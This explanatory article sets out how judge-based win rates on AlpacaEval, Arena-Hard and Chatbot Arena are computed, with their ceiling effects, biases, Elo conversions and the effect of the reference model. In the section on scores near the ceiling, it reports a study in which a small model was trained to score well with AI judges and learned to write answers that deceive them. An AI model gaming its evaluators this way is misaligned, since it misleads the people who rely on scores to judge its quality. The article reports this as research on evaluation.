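# What judge-based win rates measure: ceiling effects, remaining biases and the size of meaningful gaps

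## How is a judge-based win rate computed?

A judge-based win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a language model, the judge, prefers the answers of the chat model under test, the candidate, to those of a fixed reference model. Papers also call the reference model the baseline or anchor. A tie counts as half a win. Developers use such scores because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but not a travel blog post or a plan for restructuring a database, and people who could mark them are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed strong language models as cheap substitutes for human raters. The win rate therefore uses a few hundred prompts to represent everything users might ask, and a model's verdicts in place of people's.

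AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are two of the best-known benchmarks of this kind. Their designers checked both against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from real users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) includes, as a sample, a request for software that counts the faces in each frame of a video and displays the number in the edited video. Suppose a candidate model has to answer this request.

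The candidate model answers each question once. The benchmark's maintainers distribute the reference model's answers as a file, so an evaluator pays only for the candidate's answers and the judge's work. *Add Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark support* (bzantium, 2026) automates this step for an NVIDIA evaluation toolkit. Its script downloads 750 questions and the stored answers of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and matches them by question identifier.

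A program then assembles the judge prompt, containing the user's request, the two answers under neutral labels ("Assistant A" and "Assistant B") and a page of instructions. Arena-Hard's instructions, which Yorke (2026) studied in detail in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tell the judge to write its own answer first and then to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. Writing an answer first can help the judge catch errors. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on simple mathematics questions, some of which it could solve when asked separately. A prompt that made it reason through the problem first cut the failures to 6. The judge finishes with one of five labels: A is much better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, B is much better.

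The program then sends everything again with the two answers in reverse order. Yorke codes the five labels from −2 to +2, with positive scores favoring the candidate in either order, and averages the two calls. If the judge rates the candidate slightly better in the first call and calls a tie in the second, the average is +0.5, a narrow win. With 500 prompts, this gives 1,000 verdicts for each candidate.

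### From verdicts to a percentage

Write v for the result on one prompt: 1 if the judge prefers the candidate, ½ for a tie, 0 if the judge prefers the reference. With N prompts,

win rate = 100 × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

If the judge sees both orders, v can be the mean of the two results, so the face-counting prompt would contribute ¾. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that AlpacaEval's current version instead records the probability the judge assigns to the candidate's answer being better, so v can take any value between 0 and 1. The same win rate of 60 percent can then come from confident wins on three fifths of the prompts or from a slight preference for the candidate on all of them.

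A win rate of 50% means that the judge's preferences for the candidate and the reference balance out over the whole prompt set. A model compared with its own stored answers scores 50 by construction, so the reference model is listed at exactly 50.0 on these leaderboards, with no margin of error. Swapping the candidate and the reference turns a score of 70 into 30. A win rate doesn't measure absolute quality, since both answers to a prompt may be wrong. A candidate also scores 50 if it wins every coding prompt and loses every writing prompt in a set with equal numbers of each.

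Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win. A candidate with six slight wins and four strong losses has a plain win rate of 60 percent, but under Arena-Hard's weights it has 6 wins against 12 losses, which lowers its score to 33 percent. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, chose the heavier penalty because they found that it separates models better. That is a reasonable aim for a benchmark, but the resulting figure is no longer a share of prompts. Implementations also differ, so two papers can report an "Arena-Hard win rate" that they computed differently. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preference data, reports Arena-Hard win rates from one judge call per prompt, with the sides assigned at random.

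### Position bias and other confounders

The second call exists because judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each first-turn question in their MT-bench test set and showing each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 percent and Claude-v1 in 23.8 percent. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first three times out of four. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart, and all three judges are now old, but newer judges still show the bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges and concluded that the bias is not due to chance and that its strength depends heavily on the quality gap between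 the two answers.

Swapping the order cancels position bias because the candidate's answer comes first in one call and the reference's answer comes first in the other. If a judge always picks the first answer, each side gets one win and the prompt counts as a tie, which favors neither model but gives no information about which is better. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. Under that rule, the face-counting example would be a tie. AlpacaEval makes only one call per prompt, in random order, which is cheaper but leaves individual verdicts exposed to position bias. It relies on averaging over its 805 prompts to even out the bias.

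Position is easy to deal with because the evaluator controls the order of the answers and can swap it. Swapping doesn't remove the effects of features of the answers themselves, which can be confounders. A confounder, in the broad sense used here, is any feature other than answer quality that affects the verdict and differs between models. Suppose two models give equally correct answers, but one writes twice as much. If the judge favours long answers, the wordier model will have the higher win rate, whichever answer comes first. AlpacaEval now reports by default a length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate the result for answers of equal length.

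### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo points

A win rate describes one pair of models. To place many models on a common scale, leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model i a single strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

Equal strengths give a win probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one unit gives 73 percent. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change them. Fitting the model means choosing the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The formula can be rearranged as s_i − s_j = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that i wins, so the difference in strength is the log-odds that i wins.

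Many leaderboards report these strengths in Elo points, the unit used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. On this scale a win rate of 60 percent corresponds to a lead of 70 points, 75 percent to 191, 90 percent to 382 and 99 percent to 798. The nine percentage points from 90 to 99 span more of the scale than the forty from 50 to 90. Near 50 percent, a lead that looks large in points can be a small margin in votes. In the sample ranking published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind Chatbot Arena's leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro stands 45 points above o3, an expected win rate of about 56 percent.

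Chatbot Arena once computed true Elo ratings, which change after every battle, so the final ratings depended on the order of the votes. The platform switched to Bradley–Terry, which fits all votes together, because the fitted strengths are better statistical estimates (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Arena-Hard's first version also fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, then converted them back into win rates against the reference model. When every comparison involves the same reference model, a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives the log-odds of each candidate's win rate, so the ranking doesn't change. The method matters more when models are compared in many different pairings, or when analysts add terms for length and formatting.

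### Why benchmarks use one reference model

The alternative to a single reference model is to compare every model with every other, but the number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of models, since M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared all pairs of 22 models on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. Using a single reference model took 16,500. For 44 models, the totals would be 709,500 and 33,000. A fixed reference also makes the leaderboard easy to extend, because adding a model takes only 750 new comparisons.

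Comparing each model only with a reference gives no direct evidence about how any two candidates compare with each other. Suppose model A beats the reference 75 percent of the time and model B beats it 60 percent of the time. Their odds against the reference are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A would beat B at 2 to 1, or on about 67 percent of prompts. This prediction holds only if preferences are consistent enough to be described by one number per model, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges' preferences were circular, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

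### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval, from Stanford researchers, has 805 instructions from five older test sets. Most are short, and the evaluation toolkit EvalScope gives their average length as 165 characters. The first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo for both. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. The documentation recommends the benchmark for quick checks during development but advises against relying on it for decisions such as whether to release a model.

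AlpacaEval is still in use but appears to be no longer updated. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, its code last changed on 27 December 2024, though that record was last refreshed in March 2025. EvalScope still offers AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference and the November 2023 version of that model as the default judge, but doesn't support the length-controlled score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions as their second dataset in 2026.

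Arena-Hard has harder prompts. For version 0.1, in April 2024, Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 user requests from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics and had language models score each request on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500. The reference was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts, mostly in software engineering and mathematics, plus 250 creative-writing requests. The reference for the hard prompts is o3-mini. The project's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

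Throughout 2026, researchers used this version to evaluate models and also studied the version itself. Yorke's experiments on it date from October. Reproducing a published score takes some care. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, bzantium obtained 40.8 for the open model Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.8 on the official leaderboard, and attributed the difference to generation settings and random variation.

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 under LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models that the platform selects. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the models' names appear only after the vote. The site uses no reference model or fixed list of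 prompts. It had gathered some 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of its rankings. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, in an announcement dated 28 January 2026 on its news page. Arena reports more than 5 million monthly users.

The main evidence for both automatic benchmarks is that their rankings closely match this leaderboard's. Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of 38 models by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and found 0.94 for AlpacaEval's raw win rates and 0.98 after length control. Li and colleagues examined the pairs among 20 leading models that Chatbot Arena could separate with confidence. They scored each pair +1 if Arena-Hard confidently gave the same order, −1 if it confidently gave the opposite order and 0 if it could not separate the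 two confidently, and the average was 89.1 percent. These are strong results for the models of early 2024, but they concern whole rankings. A judge can rank models much as voters do and still often disagree with them on single prompts. For five recent judges, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a median agreement with individual human votes of 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

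## What does a win rate near 100 percent show?

A win rate near 100 percent shows that the judge prefers the candidate to the reference model on almost every prompt. It doesn't show how much better the candidate's answers are, and it hardly distinguishes the candidate from other models that also win almost every time. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. If most of a class scores 98 or more on an exam, the scores show that the class knows the material, but the order of the top students may depend on careless slips.

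### Consistency and size of preference

A verdict counts as one win whether the winning answer is slightly better or far better. Suppose someone could rate every answer on a ten-point scale. Model A's answers are 0.1 points better than the reference model's on every prompt. Model B's are 3 points better on 70 percent of prompts and 0.1 points worse on the rest. If the judge always picks the better answer, A's win rate is 100 percent and B's is 70 percent. Yet B's average advantage is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.07 points, about twenty times A's, so most users would be better off with B.

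The general relation is easy to write down. Let d be the difference in quality that the judge sees on one prompt, and suppose that d follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The win rate is the share of prompts on which d is above zero:

win rate = 100 × Φ(μ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 95 needs an average advantage of 1.64 standard deviations. A model can get there with much better answers, or with slightly better ones that vary little from prompt to prompt.

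A consistent judge bias adds to μ. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge always gives one of them an extra 0.33 points, perhaps for a tidier layout. The favoured model's win rate is 57 percent if the quality gap between their answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, but 95 percent if the answers are nearly interchangeable and the standard deviation is 0.2. A small bias therefore matters most when the two models' answers are consistently close in quality.

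Real scores near the ceiling do contain such effects. In November 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini was first on the leaderboard in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* documentation, with a score of 92.0. On a second leaderboard, which statistically removes the effects of length and formatting, it was fourth with 79.3. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to get high scores from a judge. On Arena-Hard 2.0's creative-writing prompts, it then won about 90 percent of comparisons with the reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ranked above o4-mini and Gemini 2.5. It had learned to write answers that deceive judges, including one not used in its training.

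Graded verdicts supply some of the information missing from a win rate near 100 percent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models, gives each model's average verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. If the five labels are evenly spaced, "slightly better" counts as 0.75. o1-mini averages 0.79 and o1-preview 0.78, so the typical verdict behind a leaderboard score above 90 is close to "slightly better".

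Arena-Hard's triple weight for strong preferences helps explain how both figures can be true. A hypothetical candidate with 40 percent strong wins, 40 percent slight wins, 10 percent ties, 8 percent slight losses and 2 percent strong losses has an average verdict of 0.77 and a plain win rate of 85 percent. With the triple weight, it has 165 wins out of 184, or 90 percent. The weighting moves the score of a model with many strong wins and few strong losses closer to 100 percent.

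AlpacaEval's newer scoring, which averages the judge's probabilities, doesn't measure the size of the advantage either. Each probability reflects the judge's confidence that one answer is better, which can be very high even when the difference is trivial, such as a single spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers.

### Why equal improvements look smaller near the top

The percentage scale itself also compresses differences. Since 400 Elo points multiply a model's odds of winning by ten, 100 points multiply them by 1.78. Consider two candidates, one level with the reference model and one that already beats it 95 percent of the time, and improve each by 100 points:

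- From 50 percent, the odds go from 1 to 1.78, and the new win rate is 1.78 / 2.78 = 64.0 percent.
- From 95 percent, the odds go from 19 to 33.8, and the new win rate is 33.8 / 34.8 = 97.1 percent.

The same improvement adds 14 percentage points in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

Error bars shrink near the top too, but more slowly. If every verdict is a plain win or loss, the standard error of a win rate p over N prompts is 100 × √(p(1 − p) / N) percentage points. With 500 prompts that gives 2.24 points at 50 percent, 2.15 at 64.0, 0.97 at 95 and 0.75 at 97.1. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

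- √(2.24² + 2.15²) = 3.10, and 14.0 / 3.10 = 4.5 standard errors.
- √(0.97² + 0.75²) = 1.23, and 2.1 / 1.23 = 1.7 standard errors.

A difference usually counts as statistically significant at about 2 standard errors. The improvement in the middle of the scale is clear, but the one near the top could be chance. Reaching 4.5 standard errors near the top would take about 3,400 prompts. In practice both models answer the same prompts, so a paired test can detect smaller gaps.

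In the middle of the scale, the improvement turns 70 of the 500 prompts from losses into wins. Near the top, the same improvement cuts the losses from 25 to about 14, a difference of only about eleven prompts. Judge errors can distort a difference this small. If the judge wrongly reverses just 1 percent of the wins, that adds about five losses.

Converting the standard error into Elo points shows how precision falls. The conversion is approximately

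standard error in Elo points = 173.7 / √(N p(1 − p)).

At 50 percent this is 173.7 / √125, or about 16 points. At 95 percent it is 173.7 / √23.75, or about 36 points. The uncertainty about the model's strength more than doubles, even though the error bar on the leaderboard shrinks from 2.2 percentage points to 1.0. The table repeats the calculation for other starting win rates, again with 500 prompts and independent samples.

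| Starting win rate | Losses in 500 prompts | Win rate after gaining 100 Elo points | Gain in standard errors | Standard error at the start, in percentage points | Standard error at the start, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 64.0% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 75% | 125 | 84.2% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 90% | 50 | 94.1% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 95% | 25 | 97.1% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 36 |
| 99% | 5 | 99.4% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 78 |

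Published leaderboards follow the same pattern. AlpacaEval's documentation gives GPT-4 a win rate of 95.3 percent with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and Guanaco-65B a win rate of 71.8 percent with a standard error of 1.6. GPT-4's standard error is less than half of Guanaco's in percentage points but larger in Elo points, at about 27 against 14. On Arena-Hard's November 2024 leaderboard, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90.8 to 93.0 for o1-mini and from 52.8 to 58.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The o1-mini interval is also less than half as wide in percentage points but wider in Elo points, at about 52 against 39.

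At a win rate of exactly 100 percent, the formulas give a standard error of zero and an infinite Elo lead, and neither is believable. A candidate that wins all 500 prompts could still have a true loss rate of up to about 0.6 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Its lead is therefore at least about 890 Elo points, and the results put no upper limit on it.

### AlpacaEval and text-davinci-003

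AlpacaEval first compared models against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. This reference model was useful for comparing the weaker open models of 2023. AlpacaEval's developers analyzed the early leaderboard and found that 150 prompts were enough to distinguish 74 of 78 pairs of models. The strongest models had much less room to improve their scores, since GPT-4 already had a win rate of 95.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude had one of 88.4 percent.

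In September 2023, the Xwin-LM team announced that the largest of its open models had overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 95.57 percent to GPT-4's 95.28 percent. The gap of 0.29 percentage points equals about two of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The team also scored nine models against two stronger references, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those scores can reveal differences that were hard to see with the original reference.

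| Candidate | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against ChatGPT | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM-70B | 95.57 | 87.50 | 60.61 |
| GPT-4 | 95.28 | 84.66 | 50.00 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.66 | 81.97 | 51.19 |
| ChatGPT | 89.37 | 50.00 | 16.60 |
| Xwin-LM-7B | 87.35 | 76.40 | 47.57 |

Xwin-LM-70B and GPT-4 nearly tied at the top of the leaderboard, with scores against text-davinci-003 that imply odds of 21.6 and 20.2 to 1. From those odds, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that Xwin-LM-70B beats GPT-4 on just 51.7 percent of prompts. In direct comparison, the judge preferred Xwin-LM-70B on 60.61 percent, about six standard errors above an even split.

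ChatGPT was 2 percentage points ahead of Xwin-LM-7B against the old reference, but against GPT-4 it won only 16.60 percent of comparisons, while Xwin-LM-7B won 47.57 percent. Compression alone can't explain this reversal. The judge's preferences between these models can't be described by one strength score per model, and little of this showed against the weak reference because both models beat it so often. The direct comparisons don't prove that Xwin-LM's answers were better, since they also rely on a judge and may have the same biases.

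On 3 January 2024, AlpacaEval replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline. Its developers wanted to make the benchmark "more challenging" and to reflect the current state of the art. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3 percent under the old version. In later results from Dubois and colleagues, its raw win rate on the same 805 instructions is 23.6 percent.

GPT-4 had not become worse, and no simple formula converts one score into the other. If the judge had stayed the same, a Bradley–Terry model could have roughly linked the two scales through models scored against both references. But AlpacaEval also changed the judge, the judge prompt and the way it records a preference, so the 72-point drop combines the effects of these changes and the new reference. If one paper reports 90 percent on the first version and another reports 40 percent on the second, those scores give no basis for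 ranking their models.

### Arena-Hard and GPT-4-0314

The team behind Chatbot Arena had also moved to a stronger reference model. Chiang and colleagues describe Arena Bench, a predecessor of Arena-Hard that compared every model with GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 on 350 prompts. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues chose GPT-4-0314 instead. On the first leaderboard, published in April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had the top score of 82.6 and most of the other models were below 50, so better models could still score much higher.

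By November 2024, o1-mini had reached 92.0 and o1-preview 90.4. In May 2025, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, listed 96.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, scored 95.6 when it reasoned at length before answering and 96.1 when it answered directly.

The top score on the leaderboard rose by 9.4 percentage points in the first seven months and by 4.4 in the next six. On the Elo scale, the two gains are nearly the same, at about 154 and 147 points. The apparent slowdown therefore comes almost entirely from the percentage scale, although this assumes that runs by different teams are comparable, which is only roughly true.

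Differences among the leading models had also become too small to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8 percentage points higher than Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, a difference of four prompts out of 500, or about 0.6 standard errors. Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher without extended reasoning than with it, but a difference of two or three prompts doesn't show that reasoning made its answers worse.

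Arena-Hard 2.0 replaced the prompts, the reference and the judge. When Li and colleagues launched the first version, they said a good benchmark needs frequent updates to prevent over-fitting and keep test questions from leaking into training data. With o3-mini as the reference for the hard prompts, many scores moved back to the middle of the scale. Yorke cites a published score of 48.6 for GPT-4.1 mini. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini is weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 82.6 on the first version, because the two models were compared with different opponents on different sets of questions.

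A stronger reference compresses scores near 0 instead. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, scored 26.5 against text-davinci-003 and only 2.6 against GPT-4 Turbo. Today's small models are compressed in the same way on Arena-Hard 2.0. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports 0.6 for a base model, 12.0 for an instruction-tuned model from NVIDIA and between 1.9 and 11.2 for ten others, three of which tie at 4.9. By the formula above, a score of 5 is as imprecise in Elo points as a score of 95. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 reference models and found that very strong ones waste comparisons just as very weak ones do.

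### What a score of 95 supports

A score of 95 shows only that this judge prefers the candidate to this old model on nearly all of these prompts.

Another judge might give a very different figure. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the score of the open model Yi-34B rose from 23.1 to 46.6, although its answers and the reference's stayed the same. They found that Claude rated one answer as significantly better much less often, and that it sometimes missed or did not penalize small errors in code and mathematics.

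A win rate also depends on the prompts. Before building Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-70B on groups of 50 prompts, sorted by how many of seven quality criteria each prompt met. GPT-4's win rate rose with the number of criteria met. A candidate that wins 95 percent of the time on difficult programming questions might therefore win much less often on simple requests that both models handle well.

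Finally, the score measures an advantage over a reference model that may be years out of date, so it doesn't show that the candidate would beat a current competitor. An evaluator choosing between candidates that score 95 and 96 should compare them directly or use a stronger reference.

A saturated benchmark can still reveal large differences. If a new version of a model has a win rate of 80 percent on 500 prompts, down from 95 percent, the drop is equivalent to about 270 Elo points and is more than seven standard errors. Developers can therefore keep an old benchmark as a cheap check for serious regressions after it stops separating the best models.

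## How does the choice of reference model change the ranking?

Changing the reference model can change the candidates' ranking, even if the prompts, answers and judge stay the same. If the reference is far stronger or weaker than the candidates, they all get the same verdict on most prompts, and their ranking depends on the few prompts where the verdicts differ. Judges' preferences also do not always fit on a single scale, so model A may do better than model B against one reference and worse against another.

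### An experiment with 22 reference models

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of the 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard 2.0. Five open models acted as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Together they made 866,250 comparisons, covering every pair of models.

For each judge, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all 231 pairings and used this all-pairs ranking as the standard. They then checked how closely a ranking based on a single reference matched it. Both rankings come from the same judge, so the test isolates the effect of relying on one reference and doesn't show whether the judge is right.

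They measured the match with Kendall's tau. If two rankings put C pairs of models in the same order and D pairs in the opposite order,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked open model from Google. Its tau was 0.957, so 5 of the 231 pairs were in the opposite order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818, or 21 pairs in the opposite order.

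| Judge | Best reference | Tau with best reference | Tau with o3 | Average tau over 22 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | four models tied | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.884 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-4.5 | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.5 | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 8B | o1 and o3-mini | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.904 |

o3 was the worst reference for every judge. Plotted against the reference's own place in the all-pairs ranking, tau forms an inverted U, with low values for the strongest and weakest models and higher ones in between. The weak end of the curve is less regular. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, had a tau of 0.827 with DeepSeek-V3 but 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B. The all-pairs ranking itself changes with the judge, so a model near the bottom for one judge may stand higher for another.

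The harm from a weak reference is clearer on AlpacaEval's prompts, where the researchers compared 11 models that differ more in strength. Using Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, as the reference gave a tau of only 0.600, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, from the middle of the range, both gave 0.964. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its reference, gave 0.891 and 0.782. Arena-Hard 2.0 uses a better reference for its hard prompts, o3-mini, which gave a tau of at least 0.92 with four of the five judges but 0.853 with GPT-OSS 20B.

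The reference also affects how well a ranking matches Chatbot Arena's human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.324 when o3 was the reference and 0.581 when Qwen3-32B was. Across the five judges, the gap between the best and worst reference ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. With all pairs kept, tau ranged from 0.333 to 0.514 across judges, a gap of 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 references will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. o3 is also an outlier, and without it DeepSeek-V3's gap shrinks from 0.26 to 0.20, which is still large.

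### Informative prompts

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, none of the other 21 models beat o3. These prompts show that o3 is strong but provide little information about how the other models compare. A prompt is informative about two models if they receive different verdicts against the reference. If both win or both lose, the prompt adds the same amount to both scores.

A reference's informativeness is the share of prompts that are informative, averaged over all pairs of candidates. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary candidates, A, B and C, on four prompts.

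| Prompt | A, B, C against a strong reference | Pairs with different verdicts | A, B, C against a mid-strength reference | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss, loss, loss | 0 of 3 | win, win, loss | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | win, loss, loss | 2 of 3 | win, loss, loss | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | loss, loss, loss | 0 of 3 | loss, loss, loss | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | loss, loss, loss | 0 of 3 | win, win, loss | 2 of 3 |
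| Total | | 2 of 12 (17%) | | 6 of 12 (50%) |

B and C both have a win rate of 0 percent against the strong reference, so the test can't separate them. Against the mid-strength reference, the three models have win rates of 75, 50 and 0 percent, which gives a clear order.

In the experiment, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from 45 percent for o3 to 61 percent for o3-mini. Even with o3-mini as the reference, 39 percent of the prompts did not help separate an average pair of models. References with higher informativeness tended to give rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for 59 percent of the variation in tau. But Gemma 3 27B had the highest tau with an informativeness of only 58 percent, near the average.

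These percentages make an ordinary win rate look more informative than it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the judge's five-level labels, so two candidates that both lose to o3, one slightly and one badly, count as having different verdicts. An ordinary win rate counts both as losses. If every candidate loses to o3 on 500 prompts, at most a third of all the prompts can separate any two candidates.

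### How many prompts a fixed reference needs

The researchers then calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two candidates apart. Their calculation uses a sign test, which drops the prompts where both candidates have the same verdict and counts which candidate did better on the rest. If the candidates are equally good, each should come out ahead on about half of these informative prompts. Suppose that candidate A really comes out ahead on a share p of them. The number of informative prompts needed is approximately

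n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The value 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a 55–45 split, p is 0.55 and n comes to 617. Dividing by the share of informative prompts gives the size of the whole test:

- With o3-mini as the reference, 617 / 0.61 = 1,012 prompts.
- With o3 as the reference, 617 / 0.45 = 1,372 prompts.

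Both totals exceed Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, but detecting a 60–40 split takes only 153 informative prompts, or between 251 and 341 in all. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a split of about 56–44 with o3-mini and 57–43 with o3, so the benchmark falls only a little short of the researchers' target.

A 55–45 split on informative prompts produces a smaller gap on the leaderboard. If half of the prompts are informative and every verdict is either a win or a loss, the two win rates differ by 0.5 × (55 − 45) = 5 percentage points.

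The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The test is one-sided, so the evaluator must decide in advance which model should be better. A two-sided test of the same split needs 783 informative prompts, or 1,284 to 1,740 in all.
- It uses one average share of informative prompts for every pair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this an approximation, since the share differs between pairs.
- It treats prompts as independent and covers a single planned comparison. An evaluator who tests all 231 pairs should expect some false alarms.
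- The sign test ignores how much better one verdict is than the other. With the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of the difference, the researchers estimated in a simulation that 930 prompts would be enough at an informativeness of 54 percent. The sign test needs 1,143.

Adding prompts doesn't fully make up for a poor reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their analysis with samples of 50 to 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and around 600 prompts or more, the average single-reference ranking matched human votes about as well as the all-pairs ranking. Rankings that used o3 as the reference remained far behind even with all 750 prompts.

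### Limits of the mid-strength rule

Whether a model is "mid-strength" depends on the models being compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that an evaluation of several leading models needs a stronger reference, and that evaluators have to update the reference as the models being compared change. Their list of good references from 2025 is therefore little use for ranking the best models of late 2026, most of which would probably beat Gemma 3 27B on nearly every prompt.

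The researchers also acknowledge that the all-pairs ranking, their standard for judging references, may be a poor guide to human preferences. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3-235B was the third-worst reference by agreement with the all-pairs ranking, at 0.844, but the second-best by agreement with the human ranking, at 0.571. All five judges were open models, and the researchers expect the results to hold for leading commercial judges but did not show this. Their Bradley–Terry fits reduced the five labels to win, tie or loss. They also assume that preferences are consistent enough for a single ranking to make sense once hundreds of verdicts are averaged.

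### Preferences that go in circles

Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When preferences are circular instead, a fixed reference gives misleading results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 60 percent of prompts. With A as the reference, C scores 60 percent, A 50 and B 40. With B as the reference, A ranks first, and with C as the reference, B ranks first. Adding more prompts won't settle the order.

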